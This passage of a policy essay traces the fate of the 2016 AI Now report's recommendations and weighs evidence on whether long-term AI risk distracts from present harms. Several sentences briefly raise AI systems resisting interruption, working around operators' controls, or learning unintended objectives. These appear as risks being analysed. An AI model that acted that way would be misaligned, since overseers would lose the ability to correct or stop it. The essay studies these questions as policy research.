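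The new law no longer requires companies to carry out impact assessments, according to Goodwin, or to take active steps against algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The remaining requirements are close to AI Now's list. After an adverse decision, companies must make certain disclosures, and people can request their personal data, correct factual errors and ask for meaningful human review, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. In principle, the job applicant whom software ranks 51st would now hear about it. But companies must provide human review only where it is commercially reasonable, and individuals have no right to sue under the law, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and until 2030 must give a company 60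 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem before taking action.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it. In late October the detailed rules were still in draft, and the attorney general's office had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this statement doesn't bind future enforcement, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The Chamber represents businesses that would bear the costs, but the timetable is tight.

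California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They come closest to AI Now's idea of opting out, because they let consumers refuse some automated decisions. A business can often avoid offering that choice if it lets consumers appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

### Fair rules for algorithmic management

In October 2024 the EU adopted its Platform Work Directive, which covers people who get work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. The European Commission had estimated their number at more than 28 million in 2021. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

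National law must now presume that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. They may not process data about workers' emotional state or use personal data to predict union activity. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can demand written reasons and a review. The rules on automated systems also protect people who really are self-employed. Under these rules, an app could no longer shut out an Uber driver for low ratings, the report's main example, unless a person made the decision.

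American law is much patchier. A 2021 California law requires large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and forbids quotas that stop them from taking meal or toilet breaks. New York and several other states passed similar laws. A broader California bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Colorado's new law covers decisions about hiring, promotion, pay and performance management, according to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*.

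Uber's drivers in California are still contractors. In 2020, voters approved a ballot measure, funded by Uber and similar companies, that kept drivers as contractors but gave them some benefits. A 2025 state law allows them to unionise without becoming employees. Neither measure updates the definition of employment in the way the report recommended, although a union could bargain over how the companies treat drivers through their apps.

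The labour recommendation also called for research into other ways of distributing income. In one large American trial, researchers gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who received $50 a month. Those who got the larger sum worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others. The trial tested what people do with extra money when jobs are available, not when machines have taken many of them.

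### The other five recommendations

In January 2023, a US government task force proposed a National AI Research Resource to widen access to computing power, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. A year later, the National Science Foundation began a much smaller pilot that offers academics computing time, data and software. Companies supply much of this support. Nvidia pledged contributions worth $30 million and Microsoft $20 million in computing credits. The pilot helps researchers who could not otherwise afford the work, but it does little about the concentrated ownership that worried AI Now.

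AI Now itself developed a method for assessing social impact. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker proposed that public agencies assess an automated system and publish the results before buying it. The public could comment, outside researchers could examine the system, and people it affected could challenge its decisions. Since April 2019, a Canadian directive has required federal departments to complete a questionnaire, also called an algorithmic impact assessment, before they put such a system into use. Departments largely assess themselves. Their answers determine which of four impact levels applies to the system, and a person must make the final decision at the top two levels. The name and basic idea match AI Now's, but that alone doesn't show that Canada took them from AI Now.

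Designing AI systems with the communities they affect has remained mostly voluntary. One of the best examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that built software to recognise Māori speech. In ten days, about 2,500 volunteers recorded more than 300 hours of phrases read aloud, and the broadcaster kept control of the recordings. This goes beyond the cooperation that AI Now proposed, since the community didn't need to persuade an outside developer to share decisions. It would be harder to arrange this for a risk score used in court, where defendants don't control the data or the decision to buy the software.

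The report supported its call for diversity by citing the 2015 NIPS conference, a leading machine-learning meeting now called NeurIPS, where women made up 13.7 percent of attendees. Later figures are higher, but they cover authors and professionals rather than conference attendees, so they can't show how much has changed since 2015. The company Element AI estimated in 2019 that women were 18 percent of authors at 21 AI conferences, and the Berlin think tank interface put them at 22 percent of AI professionals worldwide in 2024. Both figures suggest that men still greatly outnumber women. In early 2025, Google dropped its diversity hiring targets and Meta ended its main diversity programmes.

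The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, revised its code of ethics in 2018 for the first time since 1992. The new code asks members to take "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce the risks of machine-learning systems. The ACM can expel members who break the code, but programmers don't need to be members, or hold a licence, to work. In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether the code affects decisions. They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from software work and told some of them to consider the code. Those participants' answers did not differ noticeably from the others'. A short exercise can't measure the effect of years of training, but the result is discouraging for a recommendation that relied on codes to change how people work.

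AI Now also wanted every computer science student to take courses in civil rights, civil liberties and ethics. ABET, which accredits computing degrees in the United States and elsewhere, expects graduates to be able to make judgements based on legal and ethical principles. It lets universities decide how to teach this and does not require a course on civil rights.

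## Did the report set present harms against long-term AI risk?

Crawford, Whittaker and their team set present harms against long-term AI risk only mildly. In their ethics chapter, they argue that debate about AI had focused more on a distant superintelligence than on the many task-specific systems people already used. Someone can complain of this neglect and still think that long-term AI risk is real, and none of the report's eight recommendations is to study that risk less.

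People often combine the complaint with two stronger claims. The first is that present harms deserve priority over long-term risk. The team gave them priority in its own work by choosing the near term as its subject, which is weaker than arguing that everyone should. The second is that attention to long-term risk takes attention away from present harms. This claim needs its own evidence, because people might neglect present harms for other reasons. For example, a company that sells risk scores to courts would rather not discuss their errors, whether or not anyone is worried about superintelligence.

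The distraction claim comes from two other pieces that Crawford published in 2016, one before the report and one after.

### Crawford's essay and the *Nature* article

In June, Crawford wrote in the New York Times essay *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem* that warnings from Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. Crawford called this "hand-wringing" a distraction from discrimination by systems already in use, and observed that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", who perhaps had little else to fear from AI. Their wealth and status may explain why some dangers get more publicity than others, but they don't show that the danger from superintelligence is imaginary, since rich people can be right about a risk that everyone faces.

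Crawford wrote the second piece with Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. It appeared in *Nature* in October, in the week of the White House report (Crawford and Calo, 2016). The summary line says that fears about AI's future are "distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". The article itself is more careful. It says that hypothetical cases had dominated public debate, and its main complaint is that there was no agreed method for assessing the lasting effects of AI on the people subject to it. It gives no example of a researcher or funder who dropped work on present harms.

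Crawford and Calo describe three existing responses to AI's social effects and find all of them useful but insufficient:

- **Compliance.** A company follows the law and industry practice, and fixes problems when people complain. Google adjusted its image-recognition software in 2015 after it labelled a Black couple as gorillas. Such repairs come after the harm, and companies remain fairly free to test new systems on the public.
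- **Values in design.** Designers ask likely users what they care about, such as privacy, and build the product accordingly. This usually assumes that someone will build the system, so it gives little help in deciding whether a court or hospital should have it at all.
- **Thought experiments.** These include superintelligence and the trolley problem, in which a person must choose whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Writers had applied the problem to self-driving cars. It can't tell a city whether to spend its money on those cars or on public transport, or how safe a car should be before it is allowed on the road.

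Their alternative, social-systems analysis, means studying an AI system's effects on everyone it touches, from conception through design and deployment to regulation. One example is software that Chicago's police used to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A 2016 study found that the software made those people more likely to become police targets but did not reduce crime. Researchers doing a social-systems analysis would examine the history of the police data, ask local people about it, and check whether the police used similar tools to find officers likely to commit misconduct.

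Their best example is a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well for most patients but rated those with asthma as low risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital automatically sent asthma patients to intensive care, where they did well, so the records made them look safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 in 100 asthma patients would suffer complications on an ordinary ward, but only 5 in 100 do in intensive care, compared with 10 in 100 other patients. A program trained only on the recorded rates of 5 and 10 in 100 will recommend sending the asthma patients home, where their risk is at least 20 in 100.

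The records were accurate, so better measurement would not have helped; somebody had to know the hospital's admission rule. But Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the case, found the fault with a technical method, using models whose rules doctors could read. The case also resembles a central problem in research on long-term risk, where a system scores well on its training data by learning something its makers did not want. The same fault would do more damage in a more capable system with more freedom to act.

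### The White House made room for both concerns

The White House series that ended with the AI Now symposium also included the Pittsburgh workshop on safety and control. Crawford and Calo helped organise the series, so people concerned about present harms and people concerned about long-term risk took part in the same government project.

The public comments to the White House show that the two camps had barely separated. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on long-term AI risk, collected some of them in its *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Bostrom's institute at Oxford wanted research on how to supervise systems when human feedback is scarce and how to stop them resisting interruption. On interruption, it cited a paper written with Google DeepMind. Crawford and Calo cite the same paper in *Nature* as the source of Google's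 proposed "red button", which they treat as an example of compliance. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of AI, reported that most AI researchers doubted superintelligence was a prospect, but he called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering.

The National Science and Technology Council argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified. It said the best preparation was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety risks while also funding research on longer-term ones. It added that superintelligence should not be "the main driver of public policy". MIRI nevertheless called the Council's report "very promising" because it acknowledged the debate and supported long-term research.

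The argument depends on having plenty of time. In the report's covering letter, two senior White House officials wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's general intelligence within 20 years, and the Council expected this to take at least decades. But the Council also cited a survey in which half of AI researchers thought general AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040, four years after that 20-year period ends. Those researchers would hardly have called it very unlikely by 2036.

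The forecast could still come true, but it now looks far too confident. The Council saw "a broad chasm" between the narrow AI of 2016 and general AI, but a single model can now write software, hold a conversation and do research-level mathematics. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) says that the best score by a program on a test of computer tasks rose from about 5 percent in 2024 to 66.3 percent in 2025, compared with 72.35 percent for people, and models have improved since. Many forecasters now expect human-level AI well before 2036, but a Stanford panel thinks that scaling, or improving models with more data and computing power, is reaching its limits, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*.

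If general AI is only a few years away, the Council's claim that the same policies suit both cases is much weaker. Colorado's new rules on hiring software may help a rejected applicant, but they do nothing to check whether a company can control its most capable model. This problem affects AI Now's choice of subject less, because the five to ten years it covered have passed without superintelligence.

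### Testing the distraction claim

The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. They then answered questions about various outcomes, including how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were and how much they would matter.

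Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower the ratings for immediate harms, which also rose by 0.18 points in the first study. All groups in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). In the third and largest study, their ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that the evidence does not consistently show distraction.

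Their experiments are strong evidence about how ordinary readers respond to a few headlines. However, Crawford and Calo's article was about researchers, and Crawford's essay mentioned money and conferences. A reader can rate both dangers as serious, but a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't establish what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

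Evidence about institutions is thinner. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that Britain built its 2023 AI summit around "safety" rather than privacy, labour or human rights, and warned that talk of superintelligence could divert resources from more certain problems. This is evidence about only one government's agenda for one summit. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, found the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from immediate concerns "largely unsupported", since attention to those concerns had held steady or grown alongside it. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that such attention fell, but it might have grown faster without talk of existential risk, and nobody can observe that.

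The early history of funding fits both readings. In 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial, so Crawford was right about the millions. In January 2017 donors and foundations announced a $27 million fund for AI ethics and governance. Money for long-term research did not prevent this larger fund, though the two figures cover only a small part of what donors spent.

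### Two fields that seldom meet

Researchers now usually call work on long-term risk and control "AI safety" and work on present social harms "AI ethics", though the boundary is unclear. Two studies have measured how separate the two fields are.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted papers and authors by the safety and ethics terms in their work, then mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the fields, and Roytburg and Miller concluded that contact depends on a few people. But the figure was still 52.9 percent when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from the shape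 of the network. Just over half of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. A language model scored each paper on how seriously it discussed the other field and how far it combined the two, and the researchers checked a sample. The model classed 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged from the other field. Of the rest, 59 tried to bridge the two fields, 72 placed them side by side and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to attack, but few in either field did (1.48 and 0.34 percent).

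Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scores can't detect a refusal. A paper on fairness in lending that has no reason to mention superintelligence counts as disengaged. Most researchers seem to be working separately on their own subject rather than being distracted from it. Roytburg and Miller's collection contains slightly more pure ethics papers (2,959) than pure safety papers (2,874). Their choice of conferences affects that balance, but it gives no sign that one field has crowded out the other.

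### The case for each priority

Supporters of putting present harms first can point to people who have already lost a job or a loan because of a bad system, and they can test whether a remedy works. Reported AI incidents reached a record 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, although greater attention may have increased reporting. Some critics add that talk of doom benefits AI companies. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to overlook data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. Executives may well benefit, but that isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

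The case for working on long-term risk early is that a first failure might be impossible to undo. Andrew Critch of MIRI told the White House in 2016 that machine-learning researchers often build something and see what happens. A company can withdraw a faulty hiring program and compensate the applicants, but it may not be able to withdraw a system that is more capable than its operators and works around their controls. Critch therefore wanted researchers to develop the theory in advance. President Obama was more relaxed that autumn, telling *Wired* that if general AI came into sight over three or five decades, later generations would see it coming and "figure it out".

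The disagreement thus depends partly on how much warning people will get. Those who expect decades of visible progress can reasonably spend most of their effort on present harms, but those who expect only a few years, or fear that a dangerous system could look safe until late, have good reason to start working on long-term risk before anyone has been harmed.

Several researchers want to join the two agendas rather than choose between them. Roytburg and Miller propose tests that check a model's fairness and its resistance to misuse together, and conferences where reviewers from both fields judge the same papers. They also suggest exchanging methods, since safety researchers' tools for inspecting the inside of a model could improve audits for bias, and ethics researchers' ways of consulting communities could help decide whose values a model should follow. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the fields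 to work on shared problems without having to merge their communities or philosophies, which they think may be neither possible nor desirable. This more modest plan seems easier to carry out, because both fields could study a problem like the pneumonia program without first agreeing about superintelligence.

Campaigners have already found some common ground. Signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep people in charge of AI, include the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, as well as the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI, which campaign about long-term risk. They also have a practical reason to cooperate. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that concern about AI rises when messages focus on nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.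 Some of these researchers work for an advocacy group that signed the declaration, so they have an interest in finding messages that work.

### What AI Now did next

The 2017 AI Now report kept labour and ethics as themes but replaced the other two, including healthcare, with chapters on bias and inclusion and on rights and liberties. It also recommended that public agencies in fields such as criminal justice and welfare stop using "black box" systems, which outsiders can't examine. This was much firmer than any recommendation in the 2016 report. In 2018 the institute called on governments to give the agencies that oversee each sector, such as health or transport, more power to audit and monitor AI. This suited the institute's focus on particular uses, since a hospital regulator is more likely than a general AI office to know why asthma patients go to intensive care.

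By 2023 the institute focused mainly on the power of large technology companies, which had been one of several topics in the 2016 report's chapter on inequality. It published *Confronting Tech Power* that year and *Artificial Power* on 3 June 2025. Its 2026 publications, according to its *Research Archives*, include a guide for communities that want to stop data centres and a second report on app-based nursing work. The nursing report covers healthcare and algorithmic management, which were also themes in 2016.

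The institute also works on safety in the sense that engineers use for aircraft or power stations. It published research on military AI in 2024 and on the security risks of defensive AI agents in July 2026. But it remains sceptical of claims that AI could cause human extinction. According to the AI Now Institute's *Press Archives*, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, separated real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" in a November 2026 *WIRED* article and recommended the established methods of risk assessment. The institute also says that in October its senior director, Kate Brennan, steered a *New York Times* discussion away from "abstract risk" and towards the harm that companies cause now. This position is closer to Crawford's essay than to the milder passage in the 2016 report.

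### How much of the later divide came from the report?

The report probably did very little to set present harms against long-term AI risk, and the argument between the two fields would have happened without it. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety and AI fairness both took shape from the mid-2010s, as organisations put AI into use. Each field had its own sources. In safety, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and Google researchers and others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential list of technical problems, in June 2016. Fairness researchers were already holding workshops, one of which Crawford and Calo recommended to *Nature*'s readers.

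The *Nature* article is more likely than the report to have influenced the distraction debate. Hoes and Gilardi cite the article, not the report, when they trace the worry that misguided fears divert resources. They note that the dispute became prominent only after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* criticises, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday". By then the debate included company executives, governments and campaigners who had no part in the 2016 workshops. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing factions rather than two sides, so dividing the debate into present harms and long-term risk now leaves out much of it.
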